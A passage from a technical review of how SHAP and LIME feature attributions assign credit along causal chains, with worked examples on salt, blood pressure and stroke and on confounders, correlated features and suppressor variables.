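In a pure chain, where $R$ affects $Y$ only through $M$, the ideal predictor is $f = M$. Marginal SHAP then gives $R$ a score of zero for every patient, because overwriting $R$ never changes the output. Conditional SHAP gives $R$ a score of $0.5R$ and $M$ a score of $M - 0.5R$. At $R = M = 1$, each gets 0.5.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* works through a chain of this kind, $X \to M \to Y$. $X$ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and each later variable equals the one before it plus noise of variance 0.1. The case has $X = M = 1$. The expected output of the predictor $f = M$ is 0.5 with nothing known and 1 with $X$ known, $M$ known or both known. Conditional SHAP therefore gives

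$$\phi_X = \phi_M = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

Marginal SHAP would give 0 to $X$ and 0.5 to $M$.

The paper counts the tie as a failure because a score of 0.25 for both variables does not show that only $M$ acts on $Y$ directly. The paper's own method, probabilistic causal impact, separates them but needs a full causal model. The tie depends on the case chosen, though. If $M$ were 1.2 rather than 1, the conditional scores would be 0.25 for $X$ and 0.45 for $M$, and if $M$ were 0.8, they would be 0.25 and 0.05. Conditional SHAP can therefore rank either variable first in the same chain, depending on whether $M$ is above or below the value predicted from $X$.

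The credit that conditional SHAP gives a root cause also doesn't show that the feature is a cause. The method uses only the joint distribution of the features, which doesn't specify what causes what. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal graphs that produce the same relationship between two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a model that uses only $X_2$. One graph is their chain from season ($X_1$) to temperature ($X_2$) to bike rentals. In another, $X_1$ is temperature, $X_2$ is season and the outcome is hotel occupancy. Temperature there depends on season but has no influence on occupancy. Conditional SHAP gives $X_1$ the same share in both graphs.

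SHAP can even credit an effect of the target. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* reverses its example to predict $X$ from $M$ and $Y$, which are both effects of $X$. Conditional SHAP then gives $M$ a score of 0.219 and $Y$ a score of 0.139, even though the predictor ignores $Y$. Telling these situations apart requires a causal graph, which asymmetric and causal Shapley values use.

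Marginal SHAP doesn't favour mediators as such either. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) adapts Pearl's example of a slippery pavement, in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both wet the pavement. All four variables are inputs, but the model's output depends only on the sprinkler and the wetness. Methods that fill in features independently give no credit to the season, the root cause, or to rain, a mediator. Heskes and colleagues conclude that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects and so ignore root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers. The direct effects here are effects on the model's output, and they match direct effects in the world only under the conditions of Cheng and colleagues' theorem.

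### Adding mediators shrinks the root's share

A further problem with conditional SHAP is that each feature's share of the credit shrinks as the chain gets longer. Suppose that $n$ features form a chain in which each nearly determines the next, and the model predicts from the last one. Any single feature is then enough to predict the model's output almost exactly. In each order of adding the features, the first one gets nearly all the credit and the rest get almost none. Each feature comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so each ends up with about $1/n$ of the total credit.

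The root's share shrinks in the same way when the chain is noisy. Suppose that each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise with mean 0, and that the model outputs the last variable, $X_n$. Given any set of known features, the expected output is the value of the one furthest downstream, because that feature screens off the others. The root therefore changes the expected output only when it enters first, and its conditional score is

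$$\phi_1 = \frac{x_1}{n}$$

however much noise the chain contains. For a root with the value 1, the score is 0.5 with one mediator, 0.25 with three and 0.1 with nine. Raising the root by one unit still raises the outcome by one unit in all of these chains.

If a hospital first recorded only salt and blood pressure, then added columns for two intermediate steps by which salt raises blood pressure, salt's share of the credit would fall from a half to a quarter, even though nothing about the patients had changed. A reader who compared the two charts might wrongly conclude that salt had become less important.

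Chen and colleagues saw this dilution in a real dataset. They trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed conditional SHAP scores twice, once for these four features and once with body mass index included in the explanation. Body mass index got credit even though the model did not use it, and the scores of the other features fell. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero.

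Marginal SHAP avoids this kind of dilution only while the model stays the same. If the hospital retrains its model with the new columns, an L2 penalty may spread the coefficients over the whole chain, and the marginal scores will change with them.

### What the software computes

Most of the common defaults compute marginal SHAP or something that resembles it. For tree models, the default in SHAP since version 0.47 is "auto", according to its documentation. This setting computes marginal SHAP, under the name "interventional", if the user supplies background data, and otherwise uses a "tree_path_dependent" method. For linear models, the documentation shows that assuming independent features gives the marginal formula, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* describes an optional setting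 that accounts for correlations by computing conditional SHAP on the assumption that the features are jointly normal. Another Shapley package, shapiq, uses marginal SHAP by default for tabular data in general and the path-dependent method for trees.

The path-dependent method needs no background data because it uses the counts of training cases stored in the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that went down it. A feature that no split uses gets zero credit, as in marginal SHAP. The credit for the other features depends on the order of the splits.

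A simplified version of the running example shows how much this can matter. Let $R$ and $M$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let them agree in 90% of patients, and let $f = M + 0.5R$. One tree computes $f by splitting on $R$ and then $M$, and another by splitting on $M$ and then $R$, so their predictions are identical for every patient. For a patient with $R = M = 1$, the prediction is 0.75 above average, and the methods divide that 0.75 as follows.

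| Method | R | M |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on R first | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on M first | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In the tree that splits on $R$ first, the counts for $M$ come only from patients with the same $R$, so a missing $M$ takes values that fit this patient, as in conditional SHAP. A missing $R$ at the top of the tree takes its overall distribution, as in marginal SHAP. This favors the feature that the tree splits on first. If a data scientist leaves out the background data, the ranking of root cause and mediator may therefore reflect only the layout of the tree.

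The name "interventional" can also mislead. The intervention is on the numbers that enter the model, so the scores do not account for the effect of salt on blood pressure. A reader could easily think they do, because SHAP's documentation states that this setting handles dependencies "according to the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) explains that the setting assumes a "flat" causal graph, with an arrow from each input to the output and none between the inputs. In the running example, setting $R$ to 1 in the world raises the average of $M$ to 1 and the average prediction to 1.5. "Interventional" SHAP computes 0.5, because overwriting $R$ in a patient's record does not affect $M$.

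Heskes and colleagues named their method "causal Shapley values" partly because "interventional" already had this narrower meaning. The confusion persists in recent work. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)* cites two of the main papers on conditional SHAP as examples of the interventional approach, while Chen and colleagues cite the same research groups as examples of the observational approach.

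### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations. In practice they approximated these with marginal expectations, which are easier to compute and give the same result when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations, and they wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional ones more accurately.

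Their main example has two binary features that are always equal, and a model that returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. When both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal SHAP gives all of this to $X_1$, while conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each. This equal split is the same as in the chain $X \to M \to Y$, although here the second feature could be a duplicate column with no influence on anything.

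This is consistent with the Shapley property that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the property holds for the function $v$, not for the model $f$. Knowing only $X_2$ changes the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so $X_2$ contributes to $v$ even though $f$ ignores it. An input that the model ignores is guaranteed zero credit only if $v$ is defined to ignore it too, as in marginal SHAP.

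Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data", and give one experiment in favor of each.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults from LendingClub records. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set the top features to their averages one at a time, up to ten, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the rankings from marginal SHAP. This result nearly follows from the definitions. The model is linear on the log-odds scale, so a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal SHAP describes how the model responds to edited inputs, but it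 does not show that an applicant who made the same changes in real life would be more likely to repay.

To illustrate the case for conditional SHAP, they took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000. They then fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at each position in the ranking, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped but that correlated with the ones it kept. Marginal SHAP did better on a model with both L1 and L2 penalties, which spreads the weight over correlated genes during training. All 40 genes affected the simulated response directly, so the experiment tests the recovery of dropped causes and provides little evidence about whether a root cause receives its fair share of credit alongside a mediator.

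The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. If a patient has a very high salt intake, marginal SHAP combines that intake with the blood pressures of people who eat almost no salt. A model can be accurate on real patients and still give arbitrary outputs for such combinations, so the scores may depend on outputs that nobody would see in use.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives an extreme example of this, involving a bank's loan decisions. The bank checks the credit of 90% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, and applicants fail the check only if their credit is bad. The features are gender, credit and whether the applicant failed a check. No applicant can have good credit and a failed check, so the expected loan decision for that combination is undefined. One applicant, Bob, has bad credit and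 failed a check. Marginal SHAP keeps his failed check and draws his credit at random, which produces the impossible combination half the time, so his SHAP values are undefined.

The paper reports the same breakdown for Alice, who was never checked, but this depends on a stricter form of marginal SHAP that draws each missing feature separately. Janzing and colleagues' version takes credit and the failed check from the same background applicant, so the impossible combination never arises for Alice, though it still does for Bob. A real trained model would return a number for Bob's impossible record instead of failing, so the analyst might not notice that the scores depended on it.

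Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but in doing so it credits features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues see this as useful because it can reveal when a model that leaves out a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, still relies on correlated ones. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

Wang and colleagues think the two sides disagree about where "the model" begins. If it begins at its inputs, salt affects the output only through the coefficient on salt. If it begins at the root causes, the system being explained includes the bodily processes that link salt to blood pressure, and salt gets credit for its effect through them. They call each of these starting points an explanation boundary. On this view, no one can call a score right or wrong until its boundary is stated.

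When the boundary is at the inputs, giving all the credit to the mediator can be correct. Suppose a hospital finds that some of its salt records are faulty and wants to know whether the errors affected patients' risk scores. If the model uses only blood pressure, the errors had no effect, and marginal SHAP correctly gives salt zero credit. Conditional SHAP's even split would wrongly suggest that the errors mattered. The same reasoning applies to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know which entries led to the decision. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider marginal SHAP the best choice for most uses of explainable AI.

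The same zero is the wrong answer for a doctor who wants to know whether the patient should eat less salt. The chart looks the same for both uses, and researchers often treat the scores as facts about the world.

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured how often this happens in business research. Of more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME, 150 used one of them to explain a model, and 109 of those appeared in leading journals. Of the 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Some reported that a feature had a positive or negative impact on the outcome, some that one feature mattered more than another, and some listed the features most important to the outcome. One paper used SHAP scores to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.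 Another recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression. The survey covers only business research, so the rate in medicine or engineering may differ.

Ragodos and colleagues counted a paper even if it inferred only how a feature is associated with the outcome, not whether it causes it. SHAP scores can mislead about association too. In the running example, salt raises the risk for everyone, but a patient with $R = -1$ gets a marginal score of −0.5 for salt because this patient eats less of it than average. A patient with average salt intake gets zero. To remove this dependence on the patient's intake, Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. For $R$, this gives 0.5, the model's coefficient. But lowering $R$ by one unit lowers $Y$ by 1.5, so a doctor who used the coefficient to predict the benefit of eating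 less salt would still miss two thirds of it.

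## How LIME divides credit along a causal chain

LIME changes each feature independently when it makes altered copies of a case, so it ignores the effect of a root cause on its mediator, much as marginal SHAP does. By default, it also groups values into bins, which can reverse the ranking of the root cause and the mediator.

### The algorithm for tabular data

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version for tables of numbers. For continuous features, it works as follows:

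1. LIME splits each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. To make an altered patient, it picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. By default it makes 5,000 altered patients.
3. It runs the model on each of them. It also records, for each feature, a 1 if the new value is in the same bin as the real patient's value and a 0 if not.
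4. It gives each altered patient the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features that changed bins. The kernel width $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75d}$ by default, where $d$ is the number of features.
5. It fits a linear regression from the 1s and 0s to the model's outputs, with an L2 penalty, and shows the features with the largest coefficients. Users can also have LIME select a few features before this fit.

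Step 2 draws every feature separately, so salt intake and blood pressure are unrelated among the altered patients even if they are strongly correlated in the hospital's data. The weights also do little to keep the explanation local, since with two features, an altered patient who differs from the original patient on both still has a weight of 0.51. With 5,000 samples, the default penalty has almost no effect on the fit.

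### Without bins, LIME measures slopes

Users can switch off the binning, and LIME then fits the regression to the feature values themselves. For the running example's predictor, $f = M + 0.5R$, the best-fitting linear model is $f$ itself. LIME therefore gives $R$ a score of 0.5 and $M$ a score of 1.0 for every patient. (If the software first rescales the features to the same variance, the scores are 0.5 and 1.41.)

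If the model is curved, its slope varies from place to place, and LIME averages it. Suppose that the altered values are normally distributed, the weights are Gaussian and the penalty is negligible. Then LIME's score for feature $j$ is

$$\ell_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(x_j, f)}{\mathrm{Var}_w(x_j)} = \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

The subscript $w$ means that the altered patients count according to their weights. The first equality holds because the features vary independently, so the regression can treat each one separately. The second is Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution. The partial derivative measures how the output changes when $x_j$ changes and every other input stays the same, so the score for salt leaves out any effect of salt on blood pressure.

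In a pure chain, the ideal predictor is $f = M$, so the slope for $R$ is zero everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's default version, which uses bins, also gives a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model does not use. They confirmed this on a model of wine quality that ignored six of its inputs.

Like marginal SHAP scores, these slopes depend on how training divided the weight among the features. LIME ranks the root cause first if the hospital measures $M$ badly enough, and gives the root cause a slope of zero if an L1 penalty removed it from the model.

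Selecting features before the fit can hide a root cause that the model uses. If LIME can keep only one feature of $f = M + 0.5R$, it keeps $M$, which accounts for 2.0 units of the output variance among the altered patients, compared with 0.25 for $R$. The score for $M$ stays at 1.0, and salt ($R$) disappears from the chart.

These slopes differ from SHAP's contributions. For the patient with $R = -1$, whose marginal SHAP score for salt is −0.5, LIME without bins gives 0.5, because eating more salt would raise the prediction. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested which kind of score better helps people judge how changing a feature would affect a model's prediction. Simulated users were significantly more accurate with LIME. Some crowd workers also did well with LIME, while those given SHAP scores generally did no better than guessing. The study did not test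 how well people judged effects on the real outcome.

### Bins can reverse the ranking

With the default bins, LIME's scores are no longer slopes. For a linear model in which feature $j$ has the coefficient $\beta_j$, Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with enough samples, the score is

$$\ell_j = \beta_j\Bigl(m_{j}^{*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq b^*} m_{j,b}\Bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins, $m_{j,b}$ is the mean of the altered values in bin $b$, $b^*$ is the patient's own bin and $m_j^*$ is the mean in that bin. The score is the model's coefficient times the difference between the mean in the patient's bin and the average of the means in the other bins. It resembles the marginal SHAP formula, $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, but uses $m_j^*$ instead of the patient's own value, $x_j$.

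In the running example with normal noise, the top quarter begins at 0.67 for $R$ and 0.95 for $M$, so a patient with $R = M = 1$ is in the top quarter for both. The table applies the formula to this patient and two others, assuming a large training set.

| Patient | LIME without bins: R, M | LIME with four bins: R, M | Marginal SHAP: R, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, M = 1 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.92, 2.60 | 0.5, 1.0 |
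| R = 1, M = 0.9 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.92, 0.62 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| R = −1, M = 1 | 0.5, 1.0 | −0.92, 2.60 | −0.5, 1.0 |

Lowering $M$ from 1 to 0.9 moves it into the next bin and cuts its score from 2.60 to 0.62, so the root cause now ranks first, even though the model, the causal graph and the patient's salt intake are unchanged. But two patients whose features all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, however much their predictions differ.

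The number of bins also affects the scores. With an odd number, a feature can get a score of zero for a patient in the middle bin, however large the model's coefficient is, because the bins on either side cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a ten-feature linear model's prediction for one case near the centre of the data. With four bins the scores were clearly different from zero, but with five nearly all of them vanished.

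### Kernel width, unusual inputs and sampling noise

For a linear model, the kernel width has no effect on the default scores. For a curved one, it determines which part of the curve LIME measures. Suppose the model is $f = \tfrac12 M^2 + 0.5R$, the patient has $M = 2$, and LIME uses no bins and draws altered values around the population average. The score for $R$ is always 0.5, while the score for $M$ is the weighted average of $M$ among the altered patients:

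$$\ell_M = \frac{4}{\nu^2 + 2}$$

This is close to 2 for a very narrow kernel, 1 at $\nu^2 = 2$ and 0.33 at $\nu^2 = 10$. LIME therefore ranks the mediator first when the kernel is narrow and the root cause first when it is wide. In an experiment on the wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg saw a score change sign as they varied the width.

An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), weighted the altered cases by their actual distance from the real one instead of by the number of changed bins. In that version, the kernel width matters even for linear models. The model $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ depends equally strongly on both features, but with a kernel width of 1 their scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. When the width was reduced to 0.53, the second feature's score shrank to zero. A root cause and a mediator with equal weight in a model could therefore get very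 different scores.

When a model has sharp thresholds, which are common in decision trees, LIME can also credit a feature that couldn't change the output on its own. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both $R$ and $M$ are in their top quarter and 0 otherwise. For a patient with high $R$ and low $M$, changing $R$ alone cannot affect the output. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas, default LIME still gives $R$ a score of 0.23, because many of the altered patients have high $M$. A doctor might wrongly conclude that this patient's salt intake was affecting the prediction.

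Like marginal SHAP, LIME runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, argues that LIME's scores often fail for this reason. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) measured how much the choice of altered inputs matters by explaining 250 predictions of a random forest trained on US census records, with binning switched off. As a reference, Burger fitted LIME's regression to whole records resampled from the real people most similar to each case, which keeps the natural links between features.

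| Source of the altered records | Cases in which the top feature changed |
|---|---|
| A second draw from the same similar people | 8.0% |
| The reference records, with each feature shuffled separately | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% |

The first row shows sampling noise. Shuffling breaks the links between features but keeps each feature's values, so the rise from 8.0% to 20.4% indicates how much those links matter. Models fitted to the shuffled records predicted the forest's output for similar real people almost as well as the reference did, so a good fit does not guarantee a stable ranking. LIME's own sampler gave nearly three times the squared error, and a detector flagged 36% of its records as unusual, compared with 10% of real ones. That sampler also draws from the whole population instead of from similar people, so treating features as independent may not fully explain the 90%.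 Burger's results show that the scores are sensitive to the sampling, but they cannot show which scores are right because the census data have no known correct ranking.

### Sampling along causal relations

Several variants of LIME try to generate more realistic cases. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), SEGAL and GMM-LIME sample from a model of the data's distribution. Other variants change where LIME samples. US-LIME, described in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), favours samples close to both the case and the model's decision boundary. None of these variants requires information about which features cause which.

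*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) introduces CALIME, a method that does use causal directions. CALIME infers a causal graph from the data, assuming no hidden confounders, and trains a regression to predict each feature from its causes. To make an altered case, it changes some root features, then uses the regressions to recompute the features that depend on them. If age affects education, for example, CALIME changes a customer's education only when it also changes their age.

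Letting the mediator respond to the root cause does not give the root cause credit for its total effect, because the final regression still separates the two features. If altered patients follow $M = R + U_M$, fitting $f = M + 0.5R$ on both features gives 0.5 for $R$ and 1.0 for $M$, as before. The coefficient on $R$ equals the total effect of 1.5 only if the fit leaves out $M$, because the coefficient then includes the change that passes through $M$.

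CALIME's way of recomputing features can make the division of credit arbitrary. Cinquini and Guidotti describe using the regression's prediction as the new value, and they mention no added noise. If there is none, every altered patient in the running example would have $M = R$ and an output of $1.5R$, so any two scores that add up to 1.5 would fit perfectly. CALIME's L1 penalty would not make the split unique, because it is the same for every such pair of non-negative scores.

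Cinquini and Guidotti's one worked comparison of CALIME with LIME does not show credit moving to the root. They explained a model's decision about whether a banknote was genuine, using three image features linked in a chain from "entropy" to "variance" to "curtosis". CALIME gave much higher scores than LIME to variance and curtosis, the two downstream features. They report no such rise for entropy, the root.

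In their wider tests, CALIME usually imitated the model better than LIME. On red wine data, for instance, its $R^2$ (the share of variation in the model's output that the linear fit reproduces) was 0.68, compared with 0.49 for LIME. However, they tested each method on its own altered cases, and cases that follow a few causal relations may be easier to fit. They also tested how realistic the altered cases and how stable the explanations were, but did not compare the explanations' scores with known causal effects.

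Which features a method alters can affect credit more than how it alters them. *On Understanding the Influence of Controllable Factors with a Feature Attribution Algorithm* (Kovvuri, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method inspired by LIME that alters only features people can control. In a model of lung cancer survival, age, ethnicity, sex and height therefore all got zero credit. If an analyst applied the same restriction to LIME in the running example and held blood pressure fixed, salt would get all the credit. Salt's score would still be 0.5, because the restriction removes blood pressure's credit without adding salt's indirect effect to its score.

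### Direct evidence on root causes and mediators

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run LIME on a known causal chain and compared its scores for a root cause and a mediator with their true effects. The evidence that LIME favours direct effects comes from its algorithm and the mathematics above. This evidence is strong for linear models when LIME does not bin the features, and weaker for curved models or LIME's default settings.

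The closest results come from ALARM, a simulated patient-monitoring network of 37 variables with a known causal graph. Wizwand's *Ranking direct causal variables on Alarm HISTORY*, a leaderboard with results dated December 2025, shows how highly each method ranked the direct causes of one variable. LIME's average rank was 1, the best possible, and SHAP's was 1.64. In Wizwand's *Ranking direct causal variables on Alarm SHUNT*, the averages were 6.96 for LIME and 37.5 for SHAP. An average rank of 37.5 is impossible among 36 candidate variables, so the second test probably counted each level of a variable as a separate feature.

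These results suggest that LIME can pick out direct causes, but they don't compare a mediator with a root cause. In the standard ALARM network, the only direct cause of "history" is heart failure, and the direct causes of "shunt" are intubation and a blood clot in the lung. None of these three variables has a cause in the network, so each is both a proximate variable and a root cause.

Other tests answer different questions. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) applies LIME to data from simple causal graphs, but studies disparities in the explanations, not how they divide credit between causes. *Causal SHAP* (2025) compares scores with known effects in two simulated medical datasets, but all six methods it compares are based on Shapley values. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods against known correct explanations. They found that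 correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did, and that quality fell as they added features, especially for LIME.

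## How confounding and correlation send credit to variables that are not causes

Besides favoring features close to the outcome, SHAP and LIME can credit a feature that has no effect on the outcome. This can happen because the feature and the outcome share a cause or an effect, or because the feature correlates with one the model uses. The resulting charts can look as if the method gives more credit to mediators, but the remedies are different.

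### A common cause makes a non-cause predictive

Suppose the hospital also asks patients how thirsty they are. Salt causes thirst, so $T = R + U_T$, where the noise $U_T$ has variance 1. Thirst has no effect on the risk of stroke. The graph contains the fork $T \leftarrow R \rightarrow Y$, and thirsty patients have more strokes only because they eat more salt.

If the hospital records salt intake exactly, the ideal predictor is still $M + 0.5R$, which ignores thirst. If it doesn't record salt, the model has to estimate it. Blood pressure and thirst each equal $R$ plus noise of variance 1, so with normal noise the best estimate of $R$ is $(M + T)/3$, and the predictor becomes

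$$f = M + 0.5\cdot\frac{M+T}{3} \approx 1.17M + 0.17T$$

Marginal SHAP and LIME now credit thirst, although relieving it would not prevent any strokes. They also overstate the effect of blood pressure, whose true effect is 1.0.

Dillon and colleagues show the same problem at a larger scale in a simulation of 10,000 subscribers. They trained boosted trees on eight features to predict who renews, but withheld how much each subscriber needs the product and how many bugs they encountered. The three features with the highest SHAP importance were the discount, ad spending and the number of bugs reported. Two of these have no effect on renewal, and the third has a small effect in the opposite direction from what the SHAP plot shows.

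| Feature | Direction in SHAP | True effect on renewal | Reason for the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No gap | None needed |
| Ad spending | Positive | None | Measured common causes | Double machine learning |
| Discount | Negative | Small, positive | Hidden common cause | Randomised experiment |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Hidden common cause | Randomised experiment |
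| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | A mediator in the model | Leave out the mediator |

Sales staff in the simulation give larger discounts to customers who need the product less, and those customers renew less often. According to the simulation's code, raising the discount from 0 to its maximum of 50% adds only 0.175 to the log odds of renewal. One extra unit of product need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26 directly. The model isn't given product need as an input, so it associates large discounts with customers who are about to leave.

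Ad spending depends on how much customers use the product and how recently they upgraded. The model has both of those features, so with unlimited data it could ignore ad spending. But regularisation favours simple models, and ad spending summarises several real causes in one column. Ad spending ended up with more importance than either monthly usage or the last upgrade, which both affect renewal. A reader could easily mistake it for a mediator because it lies downstream of two real causes, but unlike a mediator, it has no effect on renewal.

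Double machine learning can correct this error. It trains one model to predict ad spending and another to predict renewal, both from the other features. It then tests whether the first model's errors predict the second model's errors. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal (p = 0.85), which agrees with the simulation. When they applied the method to the discount, it estimated a large negative effect, because adjusting for recorded features cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded one. The same limitation applies to bug reports. A company could instead assign discounts at random, or look for existing sources of randomness, such as a rule that gives a discount only above some threshold.

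Sales calls have a different problem, the mediation described in earlier sections. In the simulation's equations, one more call adds 0.035 to the log odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through the total number of interactions with the customer, and about 0.13 through product need. Because interactions are also in the model, SHAP gives them most of the credit for the calls. Retraining with sales calls as the only feature brought the SHAP values much closer to the true effect. Double machine learning would help only if the analyst also left out interactions, because holding a mediator fixed removes the effect that passes through it.

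An analyst should therefore control for a common cause but not for a mediator. Correlations alone don't show which one a feature is. Dillon and colleagues consider controlling the safer choice when the analyst is unsure, because failing to control for a confounder tends to produce false effects, while controlling for the wrong feature tends to hide or split real ones. This advice has a drawback for someone looking for root causes, because the effects it hides are the indirect ones.

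Confounding in itself favours neither end of a causal chain. A hidden variable that affects both salt intake and stroke would inflate the score of salt intake, the root cause. Thirst and ad spending get credit even though they are not on a path to the outcome, so their scores can't show whether the methods favour mediators.

### Correlated features share credit

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that when features are correlated, learning one changes the expected values of the others, which in turn changes conditional SHAP scores. Marginal SHAP credits only features that the model uses, but conditional SHAP can also credit features that correlate with them. Suppose the hospital records salt ($R$), blood pressure ($M$) and thirst ($T$), and the model is $M + 0.5R$. For a patient with $R = M = T = 1$, marginal SHAP gives thirst zero, but conditional SHAP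 gives it 0.26. That credit comes from the other two features. Adding the thirst column lowers the score for salt from 0.875 to 0.72 and the score for blood pressure from 0.625 to 0.51.

A feature can receive a large share of the credit even when it adds nothing to the predictions. In Zheng and Raskutti's chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, the Shapley formula divides the 3 units of explained variance into 0.33 for $X_1$, 0.83 for $X_2$ and 1.83 for $X_3$, so the redundant features $X_1$ and $X_2$ together get 39% of the credit. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that Shapley values are a poor guide to which features to keep. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not regard credit for a proxy as an error. In their view, Shapley importance divides shared information among the features that carry it, and an analyst who wants to know what a feature adds to the rest should measure that instead.

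Credit sharing does not depend on causal order. It moves credit upstream if the model uses only the mediator, and downstream if the model uses only the root cause. For the patient above, switching from marginal to conditional SHAP raises the scores for both thirst and salt.

### A common effect makes an irrelevant feature useful

In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, diabetes ($Y$) and the carbohydrates a patient ate that morning ($C$) both raise blood glucose ($G$). The graph is $C \rightarrow G \leftarrow Y$, and $G$ is called a collider because both arrows point into it. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the whole population, but not among patients with the same glucose reading. If that reading is high, a patient who ate a lot is less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for the reading.

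In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. For a patient with a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 99% if intake was 35, 66% if it was 60 and 3% if it was 85. An accurate model therefore has to lower its estimate for a given glucose reading as intake rises. This association between breakfast and diabetes is called collider bias, because it appears when glucose, which both of them affect, is held fixed. It makes breakfast a suppressor.

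Consider the patient with a reading of 135 and an intake of 85. Martin and Haufe compute Shapley values from the ideal predictor for each set of features, which is equivalent to conditional SHAP for an ideal model. Carbohydrates get

$$\phi_C = \tfrac12\,(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac12\,(0.03 - 0.37) \approx -0.17$$

The first bracket is zero because breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. The second is the drop in probability from 37% given glucose alone to 3% given both glucose and breakfast. Someone who reads the chart as a list of risk factors would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

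Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how much credit a pure suppressor gets. In their setting, feature $x_1$ is the signal plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. Feature $x_2$ is only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have correlation $c$. The best classifier subtracts the shared noise, so its weights satisfy

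$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Marginal SHAP multiplies $w_2$ by the value of $x_2$, and LIME approximately reproduces the weights, so both credit the suppressor whenever $c$ is not zero. Conditional SHAP halves that term but adds another that depends on $x_1$. Looking only at the top of the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because with $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only informative feature.

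An earlier simulation, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that SHAP, LIME and several other methods failed to reject suppressors. It also cautions that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that credit suppressors "suppressor attributors".

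Wilming and colleagues start from a tentative definition under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that definition, breakfast should get zero credit. But an auditor would still want it on the chart, because the model uses it.

In the breakfast graph, collider bias shifts credit to a feature that lies upstream of glucose and has no causal path to or from diabetes, so it does not favour proximate variables.

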